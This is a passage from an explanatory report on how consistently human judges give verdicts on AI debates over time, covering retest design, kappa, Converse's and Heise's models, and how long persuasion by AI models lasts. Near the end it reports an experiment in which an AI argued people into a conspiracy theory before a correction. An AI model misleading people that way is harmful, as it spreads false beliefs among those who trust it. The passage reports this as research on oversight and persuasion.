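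On the contested pairs, participants took a median of 8 seconds to give an unusual answer and 6 seconds to give a usual one, so rushing does not explain why they wavered. Keswani and colleagues likewise found somewhat lower stability where people took longer. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and used the weights to score the two patients. Answers were more stable when the gap between the scores was larger, with a correlation of 0.54. The number of features on which the patients differed mattered less. One of the easy pairs differed in all five, and people still gave the same answer 99% of the time.

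Some of these people may have been indifferent. If two patients seem equally deserving, a participant can choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without any change in her views. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would not be indifferent to the choice.

People also answer questions on which they have no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this old finding from survey research to the human ratings that developers use in training. It cites Philip Converse's 1964 work, which found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. In one collection of chatbot conversations, some people had rated identical or very similar exchanges more than once, and in 20% of 683 such pairs the same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.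 In a second collection, where people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system would be, the same was true of 36% of 673 pairs, although some of those requests really did differ in how harmful they were. One person in the first collection rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and may have had no opinion of it. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues think this second person formed a preference on the spot each time, first seeing the reply as balanced and later as evasive.

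Three council members could all reverse their verdicts on the congestion charge within two weeks, each for a different reason. One might find the two sides almost equal, another might never have thought about road pricing, and a third might think of the buses on one day and the cleaners on the next.

### A changed answer or a changed rule

A person may reverse her answer on a close call while still applying the same rule. She may also change her rule, for example by caring more about waiting time and less about obesity, without reversing her answer on any of the six repeated pairs. Both kidney studies therefore also tried to infer each person's rule from all the choices in a session.

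Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. Sixty choices are not enough to recover anyone's rule exactly. When the researchers simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error, the models from different sessions still made the same prediction for only 88.6% of pairs. Roughly half of the apparent disagreement between a person's own sessions may therefore come from the method.

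Keswani and colleagues used a similar measure, corrected for chance agreement, and found that agreement between a person's sessions declined as the time between them increased. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but there is no obvious reason for errors in fitting the models to grow with the gap, so some people probably did change their rules.

They then divided participants into four groups, according to whether their repeated answers and their inferred rules were each more or less stable than the median. "Unstable" here means only less stable than the median participant.

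| Repeated answers | Inferred rule | People | What happened over the sessions | A good reason for it | A bad reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on the most important feature | Learned what mattered most to them | Got tired and simplified |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Same, from a more complicated start | Learned what mattered most to them | Got tired and simplified |
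| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way | Weighed each case in detail | Had not yet formed clear preferences |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Changed the weight of features a great deal | Treated each case separately | Answered partly at random |

The last two columns are two interpretations of the same choices. A participant might consider eight features in the first session and decide almost entirely on expected years of life by the fifth. A developer should use her later choices if she has concluded that the other features should not count, but her earlier ones if she is bored. Her choices could be identical in either case. Keswani and colleagues see this as a basic limit of learning preferences from choices alone, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

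Asking people for their reasons would help, but they do not always report them accurately. In the two groups with stable answers, participants said they used more features than their choices suggested. Similarly, some participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study remembered changing their minds but had not changed their ratings.

This uncertainty would also affect debate if developers trained a model to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues expected them to. Keswani and colleagues trained such models on their participants' choices. When they fitted a separate model to each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. In the unstable group, the error rate also tended to rise as people made more choices after the ones used for training.

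### What to expect from debate judges

If 40 council members judged the congestion charge and answered again two weeks later, six to eight reversals would be normal. The debate need not have caused them, and they would not show that it had failed. In the earlier example, six of 40 judges changed their verdicts before reading anything, which is at the low end of this range.

The difficulty of the questions matters as much as the delay. When the same person judged a kidney pair twice, the two answers differed only 1 or 2% of the time on easy pairs, against about 20% on contested ones. A researcher who took her baseline from easy questions and then held debates on hard ones would attribute reversals to the debates that would have happened without them. She needs a baseline from the same questions, or at least from questions that divide people to the same degree.

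Even that baseline may not quite fit judges who have heard a debate. Debaters trained to win will make the best case they can for each side, which could turn a fairly easy question into a close one and make the verdict less stable. But a judge is more likely to remember a debate about hospital cleaners than one of 60 kidney choices, and remembering it would lead her to repeat her verdict. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

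The published rates probably also understate how often ordinary judges change their minds. All three research teams excluded people who failed attention checks, and Keswani and colleagues analyzed only the one-third of their remaining participants who came back for at least three sessions. People careful and patient enough to meet these conditions may well be more consistent than average.

Leaving out inconsistent judges can change the results. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, people who rated similar requests inconsistently also gave lower ratings, by about 13 points out of 100. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's view on 18.6% of the requests. If inconsistent judges of the congestion charge debate also tended to favor one side, dropping them would help the other side win.

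## How to run and score a retest

Researchers can run a retest in several ways, and their choice affects how often judges reverse their verdicts. The closest precedent is text annotation, where people read a passage and label it, often to train language models, but annotators rarely repeat their work. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

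### Showing the transcript or only the question

On March 15 the researcher can give the council member the whole congestion charge debate again, or just ask her whether she supports the charge. Repeating the debate measures how consistently the council member judges the same arguments, which developers need to know to work out how much of a debater's reward was luck. Asking only the question measures whether she still holds her view. If she reverses, it may be because she has forgotten the exemption for journeys before seven.

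It is better to split the judges at random between a retest from memory and a retest after rereading the debate than to give everyone both. A judge who has just answered from memory may stick to her answer when she rereads the debate.

A person who rereads the same text may judge it differently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "negotiation", for its role in the plot. The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions fell in much the same places, but many of the labels changed, even though the expert had devised them. On kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the divisions scored between 0.47 and 0.73 and the labels between 0.17 and 0.29. These figures describe only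 one person, but a debate judge might likewise give the same account of the arguments twice and still pick a different winner. Researchers could check for this by asking judges, in both the test and the retest, which argument decided their verdict.

### Choosing the interval

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, point out that two requirements of a retest conflict. Nothing relevant should change between the waves, and people should not remember being asked before. After three months, the council member may have forgotten her verdict, but she may also have read about a similar charge in another city. After an hour, nothing relevant will have changed, but she will remember what she said.

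There is little established practice to follow. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, 15 gave too little information to work out the interval between test and retest, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Only two compared different intervals. In one, annotators who matched words with their translations became steadily less consistent as the interval grew from one week to a month. In the other, people who rated items on a scale became less consistent as it grew from minutes to days.

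In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues asked online workers to label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. There were 50 texts in each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. The 16 people who finished gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, ranging from 69.2% to 80.5% across the tasks. These rates are probably lower than usual because the researchers picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Two of the tasks also offered three labels instead of two, which gives people more ways to change their answer.

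*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports almost the same figure, 74.5%, from a separate experiment in which 22 people judged whether posts were hateful. They judged the posts again two to eight weeks later, and those who waited longer were not noticeably less consistent. With so few people, this is weak evidence that two weeks is long enough, but two weeks is still a reasonable default for bare questions. Judges who will see the transcript again may need a month or more, because a debate is easier to remember than a post.

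### Disguising the repeat

Researchers can also make the repeated question harder to recognize. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, studied surveys in which people use a table of features to choose between two options, such as political candidates. They showed each person five choices and then repeated the first one with the left and right columns swapped. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeat.

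Asking people whether they remember a question is a poor way to check whether they remember their answer. In their *Supplementary Appendix* (2026), Jenke and King report that people who claimed to remember the earlier question recalled their answer no more accurately than people who said they had forgotten it. A better check is to ask judges to recall their earlier verdict after they have given the new one, and compare their response with the record.

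A debate about hospital cleaners is harder to disguise than a table of candidates. The researcher can rename the city and the debaters, and mix the old debate with several new ones. But she should keep the facts the same, because changing the end of the exemption from seven to eight, for example, would give the judge something new to consider.

Swapping the speaking order can also create reversals if judges favor the second speaker. The researcher can keep the order for a random half of the judges and swap it for the rest. If 12% reverse their verdicts with the same order and 20% with the swapped order, the swap accounts for about eight percentage points of the reversal rate in the second group.

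Some changes to the retest make little difference. Clayton and colleagues found that swapping the columns hardly affected their results. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran recruited people who spoke both German and English, and showed them half of the posts in the other language the second time. Participants repeated 76.9% of their labels for the translated posts and 72.3% for the untranslated ones, so translation did not make them less consistent.

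### Measuring the noise floor

Some judges would reverse their verdicts even if asked again within the hour. To estimate this baseline, a researcher can repeat a question later in the same session, after other questions. Jenke and King did this in 53 surveys, most of which asked people to choose between two hypothetical candidates. On average, 23% of people changed their answer. When Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published political science experiments with new respondents, 19 to 27% of answers changed within a session. In a separate candidate survey that they repeated after a week, about 20% changed. The surveys differed, so the comparison is rough, but most of the instability seems to appear within minutes.

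Carelessness explains only part of this. In Jenke and King's surveys, people who spent two seconds on a choice were as inconsistent as if they had chosen at random. Those who spent longer were more consistent, but inconsistency leveled off at 22% after about ten seconds. About 20% of people changed their answer even when the two candidates differed on every feature.

How often people change their answers on a retest depends heavily on the type of question, so researchers should measure this noise floor on the debate questions themselves. Almost nobody changed their answer when asked their gender twice, but 53% changed their answer to a question about environmental regulation. That question used a seven-point scale, which offers more ways to change than a choice between two sides.

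Suppose that 12% of judges reverse their verdicts within a day and 16% over two weeks. The longer interval then accounts for about four percentage points. This estimate is probably too high if judges in the same-day retest recognized the debate and repeated their verdict from memory, because the true noise floor would then be above 12%. Having judges score several other debates in between would help, but it would also lengthen the session.

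### Judges who saw no debate

A control group answers the question in both waves without seeing a debate. This shows how often answers change without a debate, whether from noise or from an outside event such as a bus strike. If 24% of the control judges reverse and only 16% of the debate judges do, the debate probably made views firmer. Without the control group, a researcher might have concluded that the debate caused the 16% to reverse. Researchers should assign judges to the two groups at random, since people who volunteer to read a debate may already hold firmer views.

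A control group is also useful for interpreting changes within a single session. Rahman and colleagues' judges changed sides in about a quarter of debate sessions, and Jenke and King's respondents changed their answers almost as often without a debate. The comparison is loose because the judges were asked about masks and the respondents about imaginary candidates, and people's views on masks may well be steadier.

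### Judges who do not come back

In a study by Abercrombie and colleagues, 30 people began the first task, but only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. Dropout does not bias the result if the people who leave are as consistent as those who stay. Researchers usually cannot check this, but they can calculate how much dropout could change the result.

Suppose 120 judges give a first verdict, 100 return and 16 of those reverse. If all 20 missing judges would have repeated their verdicts, the reversal rate for the full group is 16 out of 120, or 13%. If all 20 would have reversed, it is 36 out of 120, or 30%. Jenke and King used bounds instead of a single estimate for a 1948 survey that asked people about their vote twice, a month apart. They put the share who changed between 11% and 33%. Ranges this wide are not very informative, so it is worth spending money to get judges to return.

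Researchers also remove people who fail attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer. In the hate speech experiment, 28 people finished both rounds and 22 passed every check. Abercrombie and colleagues report similar agreement whether or not they included the other six. One person who passed every check repeated only 20% of their labels, far fewer than coin flips would produce. This person probably approached the task differently the second time, rather than simply being unsure. A researcher should look at such cases individually and report the results with and without them.

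### Scoring two waves

Suppose 100 judges of the congestion charge debate give verdicts in both waves, where A means supporting the charge and B means opposing it.

| First verdict | A two weeks later | B two weeks later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The simplest score is agreement, the share of judges who gave the same verdict twice. Here it is (60 + 24)/100, or 84%.

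Some of this agreement would occur even if the first verdicts had no connection with the second. A judge chosen at random picked A the first time with probability 0.70, and another picked A the second time with probability 0.66. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

0.70 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.564.

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

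κ = (0.84 − 0.564)/(1 − 0.564) = 0.63.

The majority supported the charge both times, by 70 to 30 and then by 66 to 34. Sixteen judges changed their minds, but the totals shifted by only four because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. This is also why a panel's majority verdict is usually steadier than one judge's. In the hate speech experiment, the majority label for a post stayed the same 88.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% for individual labels.

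The table also shows that ten judges turned against the charge and six turned in favor. This is little evidence of an overall shift, because if each reversal were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The researcher should also report the reversal rate for each initial verdict, which here was 14% for A and 20% for B.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of two annotators who label 100 posts. One marks a single post as hateful and the other marks none. They agree on 99% of the posts, but kappa is 0. Kappa would also be 0 for a judge who gave the same verdict on all 100 questions in the first test and changed one of them in the retest.

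Kappa can also be 0 when individual judges are fairly consistent. Suppose every judge has the same 80% chance of picking A each time. A judge's two verdicts agree 68% of the time, but kappa is 0 because knowing her first verdict does not help predict her second. When many judges answer one question, kappa measures whether differences between judges persist. Agreement is a better guide to how often a judge would repeat a verdict. Readers can calculate either from the full table.

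A judge who picks A 80% of the time has a usual-answer share of 80%, but two of the judge's verdicts agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the two figures aren't directly comparable. By the same formula, the table's 84% agreement corresponds to a usual-answer share of about 91% if all the judges are equally steady.

It also helps to know how often different judges agree. In the first wave, two judges chosen at random would agree about 58% of the time, far less than the 84% for one judge asked twice, so most of the disagreement between these judges comes from lasting differences of opinion. In Abercrombie and colleagues' four tasks, by contrast, two annotators disagreed on 33% of labels, and annotators changed 26% of their own labels when asked again, so much of the apparent difference of opinion may have been inconsistency.

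Abercrombie and colleagues suggest using the two agreement rates to sort items. If people disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is probably subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. Their own test did not support this, though the idea seems sensible. Experts classified the items as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but their classifications did not explain the agreement rates, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

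### Why two waves cannot separate noise from change

The 16 reversals could be noise, if no judge's view changed and each judge departs from her usual verdict about 9% of the time. Or every verdict may have matched the judge's view at the time, and 16 judges changed their minds. The table is compatible with both explanations, so the researcher needs more data to choose between them.

A third wave helps separate real changes of mind from noise, because only real changes accumulate. If the reversals are noise, the first and third verdicts will also agree about 84% of the time, and about eight of the 16 judges will return to their original verdict. If judges really change their minds at a rate of 16% every two weeks, agreement between the first and third waves will fall to about 73%, and only two or three of the 16 will return.

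### Converse's model

The political scientist Philip Converse used similar reasoning in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). He had data from Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers were typically as closely correlated over four years as over two, so their opinions did not seem to be drifting. He proposed that some people had firm opinions that never changed, while the rest had no opinion and answered at random. This model predicted the correlations with the 1960 answers almost perfectly for a question about power and housing, and came close for the others. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) describes the argument and the dispute that followed.

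To apply the model to the 100 judges, let f be the share with firm views. These judges always repeat their verdicts, and the coin-flippers repeat theirs half the time. Agreement is therefore

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.84, which gives f = 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68.

So 68 judges have firm views and 32 are choosing at random. Of those 32, 16 reverse their verdicts and 16 repeat them by chance, eight for the charge and eight against. Eight of the 24 judges who opposed the charge twice therefore have no real opinion, compared with eight of the 60 who supported it twice. On this model, a repeated verdict is weaker evidence of a real view when it is the less popular one.

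Under the model, firm judges never slip or change their minds, and the others have no leaning at all. Smith reports that several researchers rejected this, arguing that people have stable attitudes but that crude questions and temporary influences make their answers vary. Smith thinks there is a continuum between having an attitude and having none. Hill and Kriesi (2001) added a third group to the model, people who change their opinions for good reasons, and concluded that the unstable group was not simply answering at random.

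Jenke and King offer evidence that people can answer inconsistently even when they know which option is better. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote in four contests with the same odds. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right in each contest. Yet 45% did not do this, and the average across eight such experiments was about half. Some may have spread their votes to hedge, which a judge with a single verdict cannot do. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that every inconsistent judge has no view.

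With three waves, it is hard to tell whether some judges are choosing at random, as in Converse's model, or all of them occasionally slip. If 68 of 100 judges have firm views and 32 choose at random, 76 would be expected to give the same verdict three times. The expected number is also 76 if every judge has a view and departs from it about 9% of the time. Six waves would make the models easier to tell apart, because about 69 judges would give the same verdict throughout under Converse's model and about 58 if everyone occasionally slips.

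### Heise's formula

If judges also state their confidence, researchers can score each verdict, for example from −100 (complete confidence in B) to +100 (complete confidence in A). They can then calculate the correlation between the scores from each pair of waves. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to use three such correlations to separate noise from change.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between judges. Let r12 be the correlation between scores in waves 1 and 2, and let s12 be the correlation between the judges' real views in those waves. Noise makes the observed correlation smaller, so r12 = reliability × s12. Similarly, r23 = reliability × s23. If views change step by step, the correlation between real views in waves 1 and 3 is s12 × s23, so r13 = reliability × s12 × s23. Multiplying r12 by r23 and dividing by r13 cancels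 everything except the reliability:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13.

For example, take r12 = 0.66 and r23 = 0.74, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's moral dilemmas, and assume for illustration that r13 = 0.60. The reliability is then

0.66 × 0.74 / 0.60 = 0.81.

The correlation between real views is 0.60/0.74 = 0.81 for the first interval and 0.60/0.66 = 0.91 for the second. On these figures, noise in the ratings and changes in people's views together lowered the observed correlation to 0.66.

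The result depends heavily on the assumed value of r13. If r13 were 0.66, reliability would be 0.74 and there would have been no real change in the second interval. If r13 were 0.50, reliability would be 0.98 and almost all the instability would be real change.

Heise's formula relies on three assumptions:

- The noise in one wave is unrelated to the noise in another. A judge who remembers a careless answer and repeats it breaks this assumption.
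- Reliability is the same in every wave. This may fail if something happens between waves that makes people answer more carefully. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, applied the method to a knowledge test that people took once before a family planning course and twice after it. In a debate study, it is safer to hold all three waves after the debate.
- A judge's next view depends on her current view and not on earlier ones. If a debate persuades her briefly and she then returns to her old view, the formula treats some of that movement as noise.

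The third assumption matters most in practice. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations can bias the estimate considerably, and that estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when views change a lot between waves.

For comparison, *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied Heise's method to 265 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Reliability was above 0.85 for 80 questions and between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 84. A later analysis with more data, *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, found that only 45% of 293 questions were above 0.70. Questions about facts were generally more reliable than questions about opinions, so 0.81 would be a good result for a moral verdict.

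## Whether a verdict outlasts the debate that produced it

A judge who reverses her verdict a month after a debate may be wavering at random, or she may have lost something she took from the debate. The delay test relies on the second possibility. If the council member opposed the congestion charge mainly because the second debater was fluent and spoke last, that influence should weaken as her memory of the speech fades. If she opposed it because she understood what the charge would mean for someone driving home at two in the morning, she should still oppose it in April.

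Many experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes only right after the conversation. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) points out that this cannot show whether an effect lasts. A few research teams have followed up with participants later, but mostly after a single AI had argued for one side.

### Measuring retention

Retention is the share of an immediate change of opinion that remains at a later wave. Opinions also drift among people who saw no debate, so researchers measure the change against a control group. The effect at each wave is the debate group's average minus the control group's average, and

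retention = later effect / immediate effect.

Suppose two groups of council members rate their support for the congestion charge from 0 to 100.

| | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate group | 50 | 62 | 57 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| Effect of the debate | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Retention is 4/10, or 40%. Without the control group, the researcher would have seen a 12-point rise shrink to 7 points and reported 58% retention.

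The immediate and later effects should be measured in the same judges. If the judges who return in April were easier to persuade than those who do not, dividing their later effect by everyone's immediate effect will make retention look too high. The ratio is also unreliable when the immediate effect is small. If that effect is two points with a margin of error of two points, the retention figure could be almost anything.

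### How long AI persuasion lasts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a policy with a language model instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged about nine minutes. One month later, the researchers again asked people who had talked to GPT-4o for their opinions. In the two sets of conversations they followed up, 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

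Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and champion debaters, on ten British policy questions. People in the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Five to ten months later, 2,782 people rated the policies again.

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) | Retention |
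|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The AI's effect was still detectable, unlike the human persuaders'. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, a conversation with an AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by an average of 21 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of the earlier conversation. The 2025 and 2026 experiments used different models and questions, so their figures can't be combined into a single decay curve. Still, it would not be unusual for a debate to lose half of its effect on a policy question after a month.

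Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds with one group and discussed an unrelated topic with a control group. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group, on a 0-to-100 scale. Two months later, belief had changed by only 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3, so the data are compatible with a loss of up to about a seventh of the effect. When the researchers assumed that the 14% of participants who did not complete the follow-up had all returned to their original beliefs, an effect of 12.7 points remained.

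These figures come from the original publication, whose data contained errors. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers told *Science* that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment, and still state that the effect remained after two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments, though it is unclear whether these included a delayed follow-up.

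It is unclear why this effect lasted and the effects on policy opinions mostly did not. The AI answered each person's own evidence, which may have left them with little support for their earlier view. But someone who changes her mind about a tax will probably hear the opposing arguments again within weeks.

Moral judgments are closer to the verdicts that matter here, but the evidence on them is limited. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as promoting an incompetent relative on a nine-point scale. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated the acts again.

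Teng and colleagues report that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. But where the chatbot argued for leniency, the effect relative to the control condition was 0.47 points both immediately and at the follow-up. Ratings in the leniency condition fell by 0.50 and then 0.67 points, while control ratings fell by 0.03 and then 0.20. Among the 26 people whom the chatbot also pushed toward strictness on some acts, the shift grew from about 1.25 to 1.52 points, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones.

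Some of the shift might also have happened without the chatbot, because it always argued toward the middle of the scale and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway. The control ratings averaged close to the middle, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out and gone unseen. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. The shift also did not extend reliably to ratings of how severely to punish the person. By the study's overall measure, the chatbot's effect on punishment was gone after two weeks.

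*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, reports the highest published retention figure, 102% after 14 days. The interval around the change is also wide enough to include a loss of nearly half the effect. The outcome was a personality measure, which may behave differently from a verdict on one question.

### Whether true persuasion lasts longer

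The delay test would be more useful if people retained true beliefs longer than false ones. No experiment appears to have compared how long each lasts, partly for ethical reasons. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Because this correction took place in the same session, the researchers could not observe how long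 the false belief would have lasted uncorrected.

The effect of accurate information on beliefs can fade. During the 2020 American election, researchers ran eight experiments in which people read fact-checks of false claims. After one week, 48.9% of the initial effect on beliefs remained, according to *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, which replaces an earlier figure of 66%. After more than two weeks, the estimate was 34.3%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This average is misleading because the effect of one of the six corrections tested at that point had barely faded, while the other five had no detectable effect.

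So a council member who goes back to her old verdict in April may have forgotten a correct fact about the exemption. In that case, her second verdict would be worse than her first.

### Careful thought and lasting attitudes

*The elaboration likelihood model of persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) provides a theoretical reason to expect good verdicts to last. It distinguishes two ways a message can change a person's attitude. She may think through its arguments, comparing them with what she knows and looking for objections, a process called elaboration. Or she may rely on a cue that takes little effort, such as the speaker's confidence or the number of arguments. People elaborate more when they are able and motivated to, for example when nobody is distracting them and the outcome affects them. Attitudes formed with more elaboration tend to last longer and to resist later counterarguments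 better, because the person has connected the conclusion to other things she believes.

Hackenburg and colleagues recognized that the effect of AI persuasion might fade faster than that of human persuasion. In their 2026 experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. People talking to the AI may therefore have had less chance to examine each claim. However, the AI retained 14% of its effect, compared with 5% for the human persuaders.

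This is weak evidence against the theory. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the intervals in the table put retention between 3% and 26% for the AI and anywhere up to 26% for the humans, so the AI's effect could have faded faster without the follow-up detecting it. Ten months is also late to compare how fast the effects faded, because both had nearly gone by then, whereas a difference might have been clear after a week.

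The assumption about shallow thinking may also be wrong, since readers can take as long as they like over a long message. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short, slow replies, people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were both dropped by about 12 points. Perhaps the long replies gave people more to think about. Comparing retention for the fast and slow versions of the same AI would be a cleaner test than comparing AI with humans, who differ from it in many other ways.

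In a debate, the opponent raises the objections that a lone persuader leaves out. That ought to encourage elaboration, which might make debate verdicts last longer. But a judge facing two fast and fluent debaters could also stop weighing the arguments and just count them.

The theory says that careful thought makes an attitude more likely to last, but researchers who use the delay test infer careful thought from a lasting verdict. Even if the theory is right, that inference can be weak. Suppose that judges weigh half of their verdicts carefully, and that 80% of those last a month, compared with 50% of the rest. Out of 100 verdicts, 40 careful and 25 careless ones last. The chance that a lasting verdict was careful is then 62%, up from 50% before the test, and 10 of the 35 verdicts that do not last were also careful.

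### The sleeper effect

Persuasion sometimes grows with time. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues noticed this in the 1940s while studying films made for American soldiers, and it became known as the sleeper effect. In the usual explanation, a person hears a strong argument along with a reason to discount it, such as that the speaker is a paid lobbyist. At first the two roughly cancel out. Weeks later she still remembers the argument but no longer connects it with the lobbyist, so her opinion moves toward it. Later experiments produced the effect only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when the argument was strong and people heard it before learning the reason to distrust it.

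Those conditions are common in debate. One debater makes a vivid claim, and the other then shows it to be false or irrelevant. If the council member later remembers the cleaners who start work at six but forgets that the draft exempts journeys before seven, a claim she had correctly rejected will start to influence her again. In Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the correction influenced belief much more than the false claim did, but they measured belief soon afterwards. Whether the same would have been true a month later is an open question.

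The growing effects in Teng and colleagues' study may not be a sleeper effect, because participants had no obvious reason to discount the chatbot. Participants found it about as convincing as the neutral one.

### What fading and lasting can mean

A judge who returns to her earlier view after a debate may have noticed a flaw in the argument that persuaded her, or she may have forgotten a sound reason for her verdict. For example, a council member might realize on the way home that the second debater never said how many workers would be affected, and no longer find the argument convincing. Both explanations produce the same change in the data.

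A verdict that lasts is just as ambiguous. The judge may still be able to explain why the exemption fails people on the night shift, or she may remember only that she decided against the charge and repeat that because it is on record. Asking her for the argument and then for the strongest reply to it gives some indication of which is true. But people often draw a sound conclusion and forget the details, so a judge who can no longer give her reasons may still have had them in March.

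When a judge hears two opponents, her verdict can also change because their effects fade at different rates. Suppose the arguments for the charge raised her support by 10 points and the arguments against lowered it by 8, leaving her slightly in favor. After a month, she retains 40% of the first effect and 70% of the second. The arguments for now add 4 points and those against subtract 5.6, so she leans against the charge without having reconsidered anything. Experiments with a single persuader cannot show this because they have only one effect to track. Group deliberation exposes people to both sides, and some researchers have followed participants for a year, but those participants talk to each other, while a judge reads alone.

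Two-sided arguments also make average retention harder to use. If a debate moves 20 judges in favor of the charge and 20 against, its average effect is zero and retention has no meaning, although 40 people changed their minds. Even when the average does move, it hides what individual judges did. Take 100 judges, of whom 50 supported the charge before the debate and 60 did afterwards, with no change in the control group:

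- A month later, the ten judges who had switched go back. Retention is 0%, yet 90 of the 100 judges repeat the verdict they gave right after the debate.
- Or 12 supporters turn against the charge while 12 opponents turn in favor. Support is still 60, so retention is 100%, yet 24 judges have reversed.

Retention measures how much of the debate's overall influence survived, so a study should report the count of reversals as well.

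A study that follows judges who switched during the debate to see how many switch back should compare them with control judges who also changed their answer between the first two ratings. Some of the judges who switched would have given a different answer the second time without any debate, and answers that change at random often change back, as many did in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas.

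### Showing the transcript again

Randomly assigning judges to reread the debate or answer from memory also helps to separate forgetting from reassessment. In the earlier example, the debate raised support by 10 points at first, and 4 points remained a month later among judges answering from memory.

| Effect after rereading | Likely reason for the loss |
|---|---|
| About 10 points | Judges had forgotten the arguments |
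| About 4 points | Judges remembered the arguments well enough but found them less convincing |
| About 7 points | Some of each |

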